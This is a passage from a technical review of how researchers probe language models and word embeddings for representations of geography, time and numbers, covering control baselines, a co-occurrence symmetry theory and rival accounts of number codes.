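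*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises selectivity because the control task doesn't look like language. In real sentences "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same random tag, so the ideal solution is just to memorise each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that got 74% on random tags, only 20 points below its score on real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests had ranked it as the least able to learn a task by itself. Using selectivity this way assumes that success on random tags depends only on the probe, but activations that keep words clearly distinct make memorising easier for any probe. Selectivity comparisons are therefore safest between probes on the same activations. Hewitt and Liang's comparison of layers is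 more open to dispute, because the activations differ from layer to layer.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes counting the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that memorises needs a long message even if its final accuracy is high, so researchers can detect memorising from the message length without a separate control task.

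### Geography in simple word statistics

None of these controls tests whether a language model is needed at all. For that, researchers run the same analysis on something much simpler.

In *Language Encodes Geographical Information* (2009), Louwerse and Zwaan tested whether word counts from newspapers could recover the relative locations of US cities. They took a sample of three to five million words from each of three American newspapers and counted how often each word appeared in each paragraph. Latent semantic analysis, a standard compression method, turned these counts into a vector of 300 numbers for each word. They then measured the similarity between the vectors for 50 large US cities and used a program to place the cities on a plane, with similar ones close together. The layout correlated with the real map at 0.53 for the *Wall Street Journal*, 0.43 for the *Los Angeles Times* and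 0.28 for the *New York Times*.

These maps are weak, but nobody fitted a probe to produce them. The true coordinates were used only for the final comparison, so a probe's flexibility can't explain the match. Louwerse and Zwaan acknowledge that similarities alone can't distinguish a map from the same map with north and south reversed.

Liétard and colleagues used probes to compare language models with Word2Vec, a *static word embedding*, which gives each word one fixed vector based on the words that appear near it. With a linear probe, Word2Vec's error reduction was 50%, between those of GPT-2 and the large BERT. With a nonlinear probe, it was 67%, higher than that of any of the language models. When Gurnee and Tegmark published much higher scores for Llama-2, Ruder replied in *Do LMs Represent Space and Time?* that the finding was not very surprising and that such studies should use earlier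 models as baselines.

### Barenholtz's comparison

*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) took up that suggestion. The first version, from March 2026, fitted ridge probes to Word2Vec and GloVe embeddings of 100 cities and 194 historical figures. R² was between 0.66 and 0.87 for latitude and longitude. For year of birth it was about 0.5, with errors of about 350 years, enough to tell antiquity from the modern period but little more. The probes failed on population and income per head.

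He then tried to find out where the geographic information in the city vectors came from. He took the vectors for country names, found the 20 directions they mainly lie along, removed those directions from the city vectors and fitted the probe again. R² for latitude fell by 0.41. Removing the directions for six groups of words at once, including climate and region names, lowered it from 0.71 to 0.27, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it by only 0.05. So the probe relied heavily on the countries and climates associated with a city's name.

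This version of the study was too small to provide strong evidence. Barenholtz fitted 300 weights on about 80 cities and tested them on about 20, so a few bad predictions could change R² considerably. The failure on population is weak evidence for the same reason. With 3,527 cities, Liétard and colleagues' linear probe on Word2Vec cut the squared error for population by 63%. Louwerse and Zwaan also found a simpler sign of population in text, as the number of times a newspaper named a city correlated with its population at 0.61 to 0.85. And because Barenholtz chose his own cities, partly by whether the embeddings had vectors for them, his scores couldn't be compared with those for Llama-2.

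A later version, also from 2026, replaces the 100 cities with Gurnee and Tegmark's own lists and their own division into training and test items. That leaves about 7,000 test items per list. Each name's vector is the average of its words' vectors, and fastText is a third static embedding:

| Source of the vectors | World places, R² | Year of death, R² |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Word2Vec | 0.56 | 0.42 |
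| fastText | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Llama-2, 7 billion | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Llama-2, 70 billion | 0.91 | 0.84 |

The static embeddings do worse on the large list than on the famous cities, and the effect of removing country names shrinks from 0.41 to under 0.10. Both March figures were therefore poor predictors of the large-list results. Static embeddings still recover more than half of what the language models do, but there is now a clear gap between the two that needs explaining.

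Part of the gap comes from ambiguous names. An average of the vectors for "San" and "Jose" is the same for the city in California and the capital of Costa Rica. Barenholtz therefore also used embeddings with one vector per Wikipedia article, which reached an R² of 0.79 for places and 0.80 for year of death. The second score matches that of the smallest Llama-2 on the same people. He acknowledges that this baseline is generous, because each vector is already matched to the right San Jose and the embeddings were trained on Wikipedia, where the lists come from. Even so, Llama-2 had a median error of 758 km on the places, against 2,448 km for the article vectors, a large advantage that the R² values (about 0.89 against 0.79) understate.

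Barenholtz also scored a predictor that is given only an item's true country or century and outputs the average for that group. Its R² was between 0.96 and 1.00, higher than any Llama-2 model's. So the worry about country labels, which the previous section illustrated with invented towns, also applies to the real list.

To test what the models encode beyond group membership, he subtracted each country's average from both the predictions and the true values and correlated what was left. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, the correlation was 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. Within centuries, the correlation for year of death was 0.12. He concludes that the language models' advantage comes mostly from better sorting into countries and centuries.

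One of his own supporting analyses suggests that this is too pessimistic about places. When he removed everything in Llama-2's activations that the country could predict and fitted a new probe to the rest, the correlations within countries rose to 0.55 and 0.53. This is probably because differences between countries dominate the squared error, so the original probe was fitted mainly to them and predicted locations within countries badly. Also removing whatever GloVe could predict lowered the correlations only to 0.46 and 0.39. So Llama-2 contains a fair amount of information about geography within countries, and averaged GloVe vectors do not account for most of it, although labels for states and provinces might.

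The strongest evidence against a simple coordinate code comes from a test that held out whole continents. Every representation did worse than guessing the mean, including Llama-2's, which had an R² of −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. When the Americas were held out, the median longitude error there for Llama-2 was about 150°. If the activations had one straight east–west axis running through all the continents, a probe fitted on the others should have come much closer. Date predictions were slightly better when whole periods were held out, with an R² of 0.19 for Llama-2 and −0.11 for GloVe.

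Barenholtz claims only that decoding can't distinguish a representation of the world from associations between words. His baseline doesn't cover interventions or behaviour, and the largest language model he ran himself has 7 billion parameters.

### Marcus's objection

Soon after Gurnee and Tegmark's paper appeared, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a broader objection, accepting their results but denying that they had found a model of the world. He argued that texts mention Dallas and Austin alongside Texas, so anything that learns from text will pick up correlations with location, and a correlation is "no substitute for a map". He pointed out that the published map put dozens of North American cities in the Atlantic, and said that a system with a real model could reliably answer new questions, such as whether Newark is off the coast.

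The point about correlation holds for decoding, and Barenholtz's results strengthen it. But a system that learns from correlations could still build a map from them, just as people learn some of their geography by reading. Whether it has done so depends on how its activations are arranged and used, which we can't determine just from knowing that the information came from text.

Defenders of probing can also say that the cities in the ocean may come from the probe rather than the model. Suppose a model's activation for "Cambridge" leaves open whether the name means the city in England, at longitude 0°, or the one in Massachusetts, at 71° west. A probe that minimises squared error does best by predicting the average, about 35° west, in the middle of the Atlantic, even if nothing in the model corresponds to a city there. Marcus also relays a complaint from the computer scientist Ernest Davis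 that the model treats longitude as a line from −180 to 180 rather than a circle. The same reply applies, because Gurnee and Tegmark chose that scale for the probe's target.

People can misplace cities and still have a mental map. Louwerse and Zwaan asked 28 students in Memphis to mark the same 50 cities on a nearly blank sheet. The students' map scored 0.56 on the measure that gave the *Wall Street Journal* 0.53, though they did much better than the newspapers on latitude and longitude taken separately (about 0.8 each). Louwerse and Zwaan also cite experiments in which people misjudged whether Reno, Nevada, is farther west than San Diego, California. Reno is farther west, but people seem to judge by the states, and Nevada as a whole lies east of California. People's knowledge of geography apparently mixes positions with regional labels too.

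Some of the disagreement is about the word "model". Tehenan and colleagues define a spatial world model as a set of objects with a position for each in three-dimensional space, which doesn't require that anything use the positions. Marcus thinks a model that can't be used for anything further hardly deserves the name.

To test whether a language model uses the positions that a probe finds, Davis suggested asking the model for the distance between a city that the probe puts in the Atlantic and a city that it places correctly. If the model uses those positions, its answer should be wrong by a predictable amount, but Davis strongly doubts that it would be. Errors of the predicted size across many cities would be strong evidence that the model uses the positions. A correct distance would be harder to interpret, since the model might be ignoring its internal map or the probe might have misread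 it.

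## Why word statistics produce circles, timelines and maps

Some correlations in text are enough to produce a map, although Marcus objected that correlations are no substitute for one. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) observe that how often two month names appear near each other depends mostly on how many months separate them. They prove that if it depends only on that separation, the vectors that a simple word-embedding method learns for the months must lie on a circle. Similar arguments give a curved line for years and a curved sheet for places. This helps explain why Barenholtz could decode places and dates from static word vectors.

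### From counts to vectors

The theory begins with a table that has a row and a column for every word. The entry for words i and j compares how often they occur near each other with how often they would do so by chance:

M*ᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

Pᵢⱼ is the probability of finding the two words close together, and PᵢPⱼ is what that probability would be if the words occurred independently. A pair scores 0 if it co-occurs as often as expected by chance, 0.67 if it co-occurs twice as often, and 1 if it co-occurs three times as often. No pair can score above 2 or below −2. Karkada and colleagues calculated these scores for pairs of the 25,000 most common words in English Wikipedia, using 2.7 billion words of text. They counted pairs up to 16 words apart and gave closer pairs more weight.

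A word-embedding method adjusts the words' vectors until the inner product of any two (multiply the matching numbers, then add up) is close to that pair's score. Word2Vec does approximately this. The best vectors come from the table's *eigenvectors*. An eigenvector is a list of values, one per word, that keeps its pattern when multiplied by the table and only grows or shrinks by a fixed factor, its *eigenvalue*. If φ(i) is word i's value in an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, the word's coordinate on that component is

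w(i) = √|λ| · φ(i)

A method that represents each word with 300 numbers keeps the 300 eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value. So anyone who can work out the table's eigenvectors can predict the layout of the words without training a model.

### Four seasons on a circle

A table for the four seasons is small enough to solve by hand. Suppose each season scores 1 with itself, 0.4 with its neighbours (1.5 times as often as chance) and 0.1 with the opposite season (1.1 times as often):

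| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Summer | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Autumn | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Winter | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |

Each row is the row above it shifted one place to the right. This is the symmetry in the paper's title: moving every season forward by one leaves the table unchanged. Take the pattern (1, 0, −1, 0), which is positive for spring, negative for autumn and zero for the other two. Multiplying it by the table gives 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 for spring, 0.4 − 0.4 = 0 for summer, −0.9 for autumn and 0 for winter. That is the same pattern scaled by 0.9, so it is an eigenvector. The full set is:

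| Pattern (spring, summer, autumn, winter) | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 + 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 1.9 |
| (1, 0, −1, 0) | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 |
| (0, 1, 0, −1) | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 1 − 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.4 = 0.3 |

The first pattern has the same value for every season, so subtracting the average vector removes it. The two patterns with eigenvalue 0.9, each scaled to length 1 and multiplied by √0.9, give the seasons' coordinates: spring is at (0.67, 0), summer at (0, 0.67), autumn at (−0.67, 0) and winter at (0, −0.67). The seasons lie on a circle in calendar order, although the table contains no dates or angles.

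The seasons form a circle because the two eigenvalues are equal. If spring and autumn scored 0.3 with each other, perhaps because writers describe both as mild, the eigenvalues would be 0.7 and 0.9 and the seasons would lie on a slightly flattened ellipse. The last pattern adds a third coordinate, 0.27 for spring and autumn and −0.27 for summer and winter, which bends the circle into a saddle, like a Pringles crisp. Researchers have also found this shape in how language models represent the months of the year.

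With twelve months the same calculation gives pairs of waves, cos(2πkm/12) and sin(2πkm/12) for month m. The pair with k = 1 goes round once a year, the pair with k = 2 twice, and so on. How strong each pair is depends on how quickly the association between months fades as they get further apart. In Wikipedia it fades roughly exponentially, in proportion to e^(−distance/σ), where σ sets the speed. A wave of frequency k then has amplitude

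a = √(2σ / (1 + σ²k²))

so slower waves are stronger. That is why a plot of the two strongest components shows a plain circle, and the finer ripples appear only in later ones.

Real text only approximates the symmetry. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, measured how close the approximation is in a 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia. They replaced every score between two months with the average score for months that far apart, and these averages accounted for 87% of the variation in the original scores. Over the first four components, the cosine between each month's predicted and actual positions averaged 0.96, compared with 0.35 when the month labels were shuffled. The researchers had to filter out most occurrences of "may", which is usually a verb. Without the filter, the match was 0.90.

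### How a probe reads a year off a curve

Karkada and colleagues show that if association fades exponentially along a sequence that doesn't wrap around, such as years, the components are still sines and cosines of position, but their frequencies are no longer whole multiples of one another. Suppose positions run from −1 to 1 and σ is 1, so that association falls to 37% over half the range. Solving their equations for this case gives a first component proportional to sin(2.03x), which rises through the middle three-quarters of the range and turns back slightly near each end. The second component is high in the middle and low at both ends. Plotting one against the other gives an arch with the years in order along it.

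Neither component is itself a straight scale of years, but a linear probe can build one by adding waves together. The calculation is simplest for a sequence that closes on itself, where

x = (2/π)(sin πx − ½ sin 2πx + ⅓ sin 3πx − …)

The sines on the right are components of the word vectors except for their amplitudes, which the probe's weights can adjust for. For a long, evenly spaced sequence, a probe that uses only the slowest wave gets an R² of 0.61. Two waves give 0.76, three give 0.83 and ten give 0.94. The first few components are therefore enough for a rough date, and later ones make it more precise.

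For positions in D dimensions, the share of the variation that r components leave unexplained shrinks in proportion to r^(−1/D). Halving it takes about twice as many components for a timeline (D = 1) and about four times as many for a map (D = 2). This fits Gurnee and Tegmark's finding that a few principal components were enough to put places and dates in a good rank order, while R² kept rising as they added more.

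Karkada and colleagues tested the prediction on Wikipedia vectors for the years 1900 to 2020. They repeatedly fitted a probe to 60 randomly chosen years and tested it on the other 60. As the number of components increased, the error on the fitted years fell as the theory predicts. The error on the unseen years rose sharply when the number of components reached the number of fitted years, which can happen with any probe that has as many weights as examples. A ridge penalty removed the spike.

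The theory also suggests another explanation for Barenholtz's failed predictions on unseen continents. A weighted sum of waves that matches longitude over one stretch of a curve can be badly wrong over another. A probe fitted to the other continents could therefore misplace the Americas even if they were in the right position on the model's internal sheet.

The evidence for the theory is weaker for places. The 48 contiguous US states are unevenly spaced, so no simple formula gives their components. Karkada and colleagues instead made an artificial table in which association depends only on the distance between the states' centres, and calculated its eigenvectors numerically. The strongest ones vary slowly across the country. They found similar patterns in Wikipedia word vectors, in a text-embedding model and in the activations of Gemma 2, a 2-billion-parameter language model from Google.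 But they chose by eye how quickly association fades with distance, and the comparison is mostly visual. They also excluded Gemma's strongest component, which marked states whose names take two tokens, such as West Virginia.

### Erasing the links between months

The circle does not come only from pairs of month names, because it survives when those pairs are erased. Karkada and colleagues describe the test as removing all sentences containing two months. In practice they edited the co-occurrence table, setting every month–month score to zero, as if months co-occurred only by chance. They then computed a vector of 1,000 numbers for each word, and left "May" out when choosing the axes. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the inner products between months closely matched the erased scores.

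Their explanation is that thousands of other words carry information about the season. "Ski" turns up near "December" more than near "August", and "beach" does the reverse. In their model each word has a favourite time of year tᵢ, and its probability at time t is

P(i | t) = P(i) · (1 + g(t − tᵢ))

where g is highest at zero and falls away on either side. If the season is the only thing linking two words, averaging over the year makes their co-occurrence depend only on the gap between their favourite times. The symmetry that the theory began by assuming now follows from a hidden variable, the time of year.

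The seasons show how this can restore a circle. Suppose we set every score in the four-season table to zero and add the words "blossom", "beach", "harvest" and "snow", one for each season. These words score 1, 0.4 and 0.1 with the seasons and with each other, by the same rule as before. The three strongest eigenvalues of the eight-word table are 3.07, 1.46 and 1.46. The two equal eigenvalues again give a circle with spring, summer, autumn and winter in order, but its radius is 0.45 instead of 0.67. "Spring" and "summer" are near each other because "blossom" and "beach" link them.

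A large vocabulary almost fully restores the structure lost when the links between months are erased. The erasure changes only 144 matrix entries regardless of vocabulary size, while the eigenvalues for the season grow with the number of seasonal words.

Karkada and colleagues also tested this on real words. They took a table of scores for the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, erased the month–month scores, and still recovered the circle. When they used the number words "one" to "seventeen" instead of seasonal words, the months did not come out in order. The reconstruction improved as they added more helper words, and it improved faster with seasonal words than with random ones. They had picked the seasonal words by how closely their vectors matched those of the months, which favoured a good result, but the test still shows that links through other words can replace the missing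 month–month links.

### Musical chords and the night sky

A calendar has one kind of symmetry, shifting every month by the same amount. Storan and colleagues extend the theory to any *group* of changes, meaning a set of changes that can be combined and undone. If the co-occurrence table stays the same under every change in the group, the group determines which components are possible, and their strengths depend on the text.

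Their musical example uses the 24 major and minor triads, the basic three-note chords. Transposition moves every note up by the same interval, and inversion mirrors the notes, which turns major chords into minor ones. They collected about 24,000 chords from 371 Bach chorales and counted which occurred close together. They then averaged the scores that should be equal under transposition and inversion. The 19 resulting values accounted for 82% of the variation in the table of scores, and none of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords came close to that figure.

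The theory predicts that the major chords lie on one circle and the minor chords on another of the same size in the same plane. In the strongest plane, each semitone step turns a chord by 150°. A fifth, the interval from C to G, is seven semitones, so it turns the chord by 1,050°, which is 30° short of three full turns. Chords a fifth apart are therefore next to each other, forming the *circle of fifths* that music students learn. Predicted and actual positions had an average cosine of 0.98 in this plane, against 0.40 for shuffled chords. In ChordBERT, a small neural network trained on chord sequences, the average cosine was 0.91, against 0.29.

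The second example answers a question that Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) raised a few months earlier in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, namely whether word co-occurrence could explain why language models' activations encode where objects lie on the celestial sphere. They gave seven large language models prompts such as "the closest constellation to X is", with 188 stars, constellations and other objects in place of X. They then fitted a linear probe to the eight strongest components of the activations, leaving out one object at a time, and used it to predict that object's position. This worked reasonably well in six of the seven models, with an R² of up to 0.65–0.85 and a typical error as low as 12–21°.

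If co-occurrence depends only on the angle between two objects in the sky, the theory predicts *spherical harmonics*, the equivalent of sines and cosines on a sphere. The three simplest reproduce the sphere, and groups of five, seven and more add finer detail. Storan and colleagues found these groups in roughly the predicted order in five of the seven models. In the 123-billion-parameter Mistral Large 2, the average cosine between objects' positions in the activations and on the true sphere was 0.92, compared with 0.12 for shuffled objects.

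They then looked for the same pattern in text, where the evidence is weaker. They chose the four of 24 old astronomy books in which co-occurrence correlated significantly with closeness in the sky. Vectors from these books gave a cosine of 0.55, against 0.22 for shuffled objects, but they could expect some trace of the sphere because they had selected the books for that correlation. The 17-million-word Wikipedia sample showed no such correlation (0.01), partly because many star names, such as Mimosa and Peacock, usually mean something else. Storan and colleagues estimate that 32 to 64 times as much star-guide text would make the books' map as clear as the model's, and think it plausible that the model was trained on that much. They didn't examine its training data, which may also have contained tables of star coordinates.

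The models contain more information about the objects' positions than this sphere does. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had the worst sphere of the seven, yet when Berdnikov and Liokumovich asked it directly for coordinates, it placed over 70% of the objects within 1° of their true positions. The sphere also weakened and dropped out of the eight strongest components when the prompts were about something else, such as a star's age or temperature. So it isn't clear what the models use the sphere for.

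### Inherited from text, and from the world

These results can be read as support for Marcus. On this reading, the circle of months is a by-product of compressing word counts, and finding one in a language model is evidence about its training text. The strongest support comes from cases where the text departs from the calendar, because the layout then follows the text. "May" sits off the circle in the static vectors because the word is also a verb. The curve of years has kinks at the two world wars, which have unusually many Wikipedia articles. The circle can also appear without training on next-word prediction. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a two-layer network to list which words had already appeared in a passage, and its months also formed an ordered ring.

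On the other reading, the word counts have this structure because the world has it. People write about skiing and December together because both go with winter. The method that compresses the counts never receives the date, yet it recovers the yearly cycle that generated them. It can do so from other words even after all the counts of months appearing together are removed, so it captures more than a list of which months go together.

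The two readings are compatible, since the order could pass from the world into the text and then into the vectors. Either way, circles or maps in a model's activations are weak evidence that the model does sophisticated reasoning about time or space, because factorising a table of word counts also produces them.

It is less certain how far this carries over to large language models. The proofs cover word embeddings, and Karkada and colleagues erased the month links only there. They did not retrain a language model on altered text. The theory also leaves out some of what language models do. Gemma's vector for "May" stayed off the circle through all the layers when the prompt was just a month's name, but the distortion faded from layer to layer when the prompt began "The month of the year is". *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*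 (2026) points out that such theories explain a fixed layout, while a language model transforms its layout at each layer. It also finds that the average pattern of attention, the mechanism by which a model moves information between words, correlates strongly with co-occurrence. But co-occurrence may not be the only source of such layouts. *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) describes a temporary semantic geometry that can arise during training without co-occurrence.

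The theory also doesn't cover the direction of time. Its table of word pairs ignores word order, so "March" followed by "April" and "April" followed by "March" add to the same entry. The resulting curve puts 1850 between 1800 and 1900 but doesn't show which end is earlier. Language models do receive words in order and could learn the direction from phrases like "from 1800 to 1900". A probe can't show whether they have, because it learns which end is earlier from the years the researcher gives it.

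## Measuring the scale on which models place numbers

The researcher also sets the scale of a probe, by fitting it to numbers or to their logarithms, so a good score on either doesn't show how the model itself spaces the numbers. To measure the spacing directly, researchers use *representational similarity analysis*, a method from neuroscience that compares the distances between activations with those a linear or logarithmic scale predicts. It has given good evidence that, in language models, consecutive small numbers lie farther apart than consecutive large ones, but other methods have found codes for single digits, codes built from periodic waves and traces of spelling.

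### Distances between 1, 10 and 100

On a linear scale, the distance between two numbers is their difference, while on a base-10 logarithmic scale, multiplying a number by ten moves it up one unit.

| Pair | Linear distance | Logarithmic distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 10 | 9 | 1 |
| 10 and 100 | 90 | 1 |
| 1 and 100 | 99 | 2 |

Suppose a model's activations for these pairs lie 2.1, 1.9 and 4.0 apart. These distances correlate at 0.996 with the logarithmic column and at 0.50 with the linear one, so the logarithmic scale describes them much better. This comparison uses no probe, so, as with Louwerse and Zwaan's newspaper maps, a probe's flexibility can't explain the match. But the distances reflect everything in the activations, including information unrelated to size, whereas a probe can pick out one direction and ignore the rest.

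Real studies use more numbers and often compare only the order of the distances, from the closest pair to the farthest. The two scales can produce very different orders. For example, 700 and 1,000 are 300 times as far apart as 1 and 2 on a linear scale, but only about half as far apart as 1 and 2 on a logarithmic scale.

A test for chance matches has to account for the fact that the distances between numbers aren't independent. With 26 numbers there are 26 × 25 / 2 = 325 distances, and an unusual activation for 15 would affect all 25 distances that involve 15. The *Mantel test* allows for this by shuffling the numbers rather than the distances, and otherwise works like the shuffled-label check for probes.

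### Weber's law

Logarithmic spacing interests psychologists because human perception behaves in a similar way. *Weber's law* states that the smallest difference a person can notice is a fixed proportion of the starting amount:

ΔS / S = k

The constant k is the *Weber fraction*. Someone with a Weber fraction of 0.2 can just tell 10 objects from 12, or 100 from 120, but not 100 from 102. The steps from 10 to 12 and from 100 to 120 have the same length on a logarithmic scale, because both are multiplications by 1.2. So if a mind or a machine places amounts on a logarithmic scale and reads them off with the same amount of error everywhere, its judgements will obey Weber's law. Logarithmic spacing alone doesn't guarantee this, because judgements also depend on the error.

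The law also holds roughly for written numbers. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) cites a 1967 experiment by Moyer and Landauer in which people took longer to pick the larger of two digits when the digits were close in value. The paper gives the human Weber fraction for numbers as 0.10 to 0.25.

One explanation for logarithmic spacing is *efficient coding*. A system with limited capacity does best to make its finest distinctions among the amounts it encounters most often. If a number's frequency is inversely proportional to its size, the most informative code is logarithmic. Written text comes fairly close to this. Cacioli counted about six million whole numbers between 1 and 1,000 in 500,000 web documents and found that frequency fell roughly in proportion to n^(−0.77), so a number twice as large appears about 59% as often. Language models don't have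 to economise on energy and nerve cells as brains do, so logarithmic spacing in a model would suggest that the statistics of the input can produce it without those limits.

### Rival accounts of the number code

AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, reported logarithmic or even stronger compression. They gave six models prompts that only required copying a number, such as "7=7, 93=93, 12=12, 1004=", using numbers from groups centred near powers of ten. They recorded the activation at the last equals sign, projected the activations onto their first principal component, and measured the rate at which the gaps between neighbouring groups grew. A rate of 10 would mean the scale is linear, and a rate of 1, with equal gaps, would mean it is logarithmic. The six models had rates between 0.54 and 1.33. In five of them, the component also put the numbers in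 nearly the right order.

Replacing the principal component with a direction chosen to predict the numbers themselves raised the growth rate in all six models, in one case from 1.05 to about 15. This clearly shows the problem with probes, because fitting the direction to the numbers moved the measured scale towards that of the numbers.

The control with random letters is less reassuring. The letter strings had the same lengths as the numbers, and in one model, Pythia, they lined up by length almost as neatly as the numbers did by size (rank correlations of 0.89 and 0.94), with almost the same growth rate (0.53 and 0.54). A number's length grows roughly with its logarithm, so 1,000 has four digits and 10,000 has five. A model that represented only length would therefore seem to have a logarithmic number line. Length can't be the whole explanation, because in GPT-2 the letter strings hardly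 lined up (0.11).

The results in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (Zhu, Dai and Sui, 2024) do not conflict with logarithmic spacing, although the title suggests they do and Cacioli presents the two results as a contradiction to resolve. Zhu, Dai and Sui fitted their probes to the logarithm of each number. They use "linearly" to mean that a weighted sum of the activations recovers the value, not that the values are evenly spaced. They ran 9,000 addition problems, with numbers of two to ten digits, through Llama-2 and Mistral models. The probes' predictions correlated strongly with the true logarithms at every layer, yet fewer than half came within 1% of the true number. In the first layer of the smaller Llama-2, the predictions mostly followed the number of digits, and by layer 10 they tracked the values closely.

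The mistakes that models make are a more serious challenge to the idea that they place numbers on a line. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, give the example 132 + 238 + 324 + 139, which is 833. A system that adds on a noisy number line should produce answers like 831 or 834, but Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, was more likely to answer 823 or 633. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of its errors affected a single digit, often not the last. A number line should also make 121 and 122 far harder to tell apart than 121 and 221. When Levy and Geva asked which of two numbers was larger, using pairs that differed in only one digit, the model was wrong 6% of the time for the units, 3% for the tens and 8% for the hundreds.

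They proposed that the model stores each digit separately on its own circle, with digit t at the angle 2πt/10. Probes fitted to these circles recovered every digit of an unseen number between 1 and 2,000 about 91% of the time in Llama 3 and 92% in Mistral. In most other bases, accuracy stayed below 20%. Probes that used a single circle for the whole value recovered the exact number less than 1% of the time. That test counts reading 833 as 834 as an error, so it doesn't rule out that the models also represent approximate size alongside the digits.

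Levy and Geva also moved activations to the opposite side of a digit's circle, which should add 5 to that digit modulo 10 and so turn 375 into 325. The model gave the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases and came close in about half. An experiment by Zhu and colleagues also suggests that models process digits separately. While Mistral worked on 5678 + 1234, they replaced its activation at the digit 7 with the one from the same position in 9999 + 1234. The model answered 6932, which is the right answer for 5698 + 1234. A probe at that position can read the value of the number so far, which was 999 in the transplanted activation, but the transplant changed only one digit in the sum.

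Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, describe the code as a set of waves, cos(2πn/T) and sin(2πn/T) for various periods T. As in Karkada and colleagues' theory, slow waves give a rough value and faster ones make it more precise. The two waves of period 10 put numbers on the same circle as Levy and Geva's code for the last digit, and those of period 100 nearly match their circle for the tens digit, so the two accounts are closely related.

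Kadlčík and colleagues studied the vectors that represent the numbers 0 to 999 before a model's first layer. In most models, a probe built from waves identified numbers it had never seen with near-perfect accuracy, and did better than linear, logarithmic and binary probes. The probe scored zero when they shuffled the vectors. The exception was OLMo 2 with 32 billion parameters, whose vectors show little of the wave pattern. It still made only 0.05% errors in addition, so a model evidently doesn't need such clean waves in its input vectors to add well.

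Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, consider the spelling of numbers as well as their size, because a string such as 911 can be a quantity or a row of characters. They asked six models to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999, then tried to predict the ratings from two distances. One depends on the ratio of the two numbers. The other is the *edit distance*, the smallest number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one string into the other, so 100 and 200 are one edit apart. Together the two distances accounted for an average of 73% of the variation in the ratings, compared with 61% for ratio alone and 21% for edit distance alone. When they replaced the ratio measure with the plain difference between the numbers, the combined figure fell to 57%.

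Models can make bad decisions when they compare numbers by spelling instead of value. Marjieh and colleagues asked models to replace a solution of 785 parts per million with the closer of two others, 685 or 791. On puzzles of this kind, Llama-3.1-8b wrongly chose the number spelled more like the original 37% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 0.02% of the time.

### Several codes in one activation

These findings look incompatible only if an activation has room for a single code. Imagine a model that gives each number n three coordinates:

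3 log₁₀ n,  cos(2πn/10),  sin(2πn/10)

The code's first coordinate is a logarithmic number line, and the other two place the last digit on a circle. The numbers 20 and 30 are 0.53 apart, because they share a last digit and differ only along the line. But 20 and 25 are 2.02 apart, because their last digits are on opposite sides of the circle. Probes for the logarithm and the last digit would both succeed perfectly.

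The result of comparing distances would depend on which numbers the researcher chose. With multiples of 10 up to 100, the circle adds nothing to the distances and the scale looks exactly logarithmic, but with the numbers from 20 to 29, the distances depend mostly on the last digit.

However, if a model's distances between numbers are logarithmic over a wide range, its activations must contain something besides waves. In a pure wave code, the distance between two numbers depends only on their difference, so 1 and 2 would be as far apart as 901 and 902.

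### Cacioli's preregistered test

Cacioli tried to settle the dispute using the methods of psychophysics, the study of how perception relates to physical amounts. He preregistered the study, publishing his hypotheses, stimuli and criteria for success before he collected data. His two main models were Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. He tested 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000, 19 durations from one second to one year, and 14 distances from one metre to 1,000 kilometres. He put each item in five fixed sentences, such as "The number 70 is a quantity", and averaged the five activations.

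At each layer, he compared the distances between these averages with a linear scale, a logarithmic scale and a power scale n^β, where β = 1 is linear and a β near 0 is nearly logarithmic. A layer passed if the logarithmic scale matched both the order of the distances and the distances themselves better than the linear scale did, and met the Mantel test. The main analysis covered the 16 layers in the second half of each model.

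All 16 layers passed, in both models and all three domains, whether Cacioli measured straight-line distances or angles between activations. For numbers in Llama, the rank correlation with the logarithmic scale was 0.93 to 0.96, against 0.51 to 0.69 for the linear scale. The best β for numbers was about 0.01. Durations were slightly less compressed, and the power scale fitted them best at 9 of Llama's 16 layers. In Qwen-2.5-7B, which he added after registering the study, the logarithmic scale also fitted numbers best at all 14 main layers, with correlations up to 0.79. A Llama without instruction training had the same spacing as the instruction-trained one, so the spacing must come from the original training on text.

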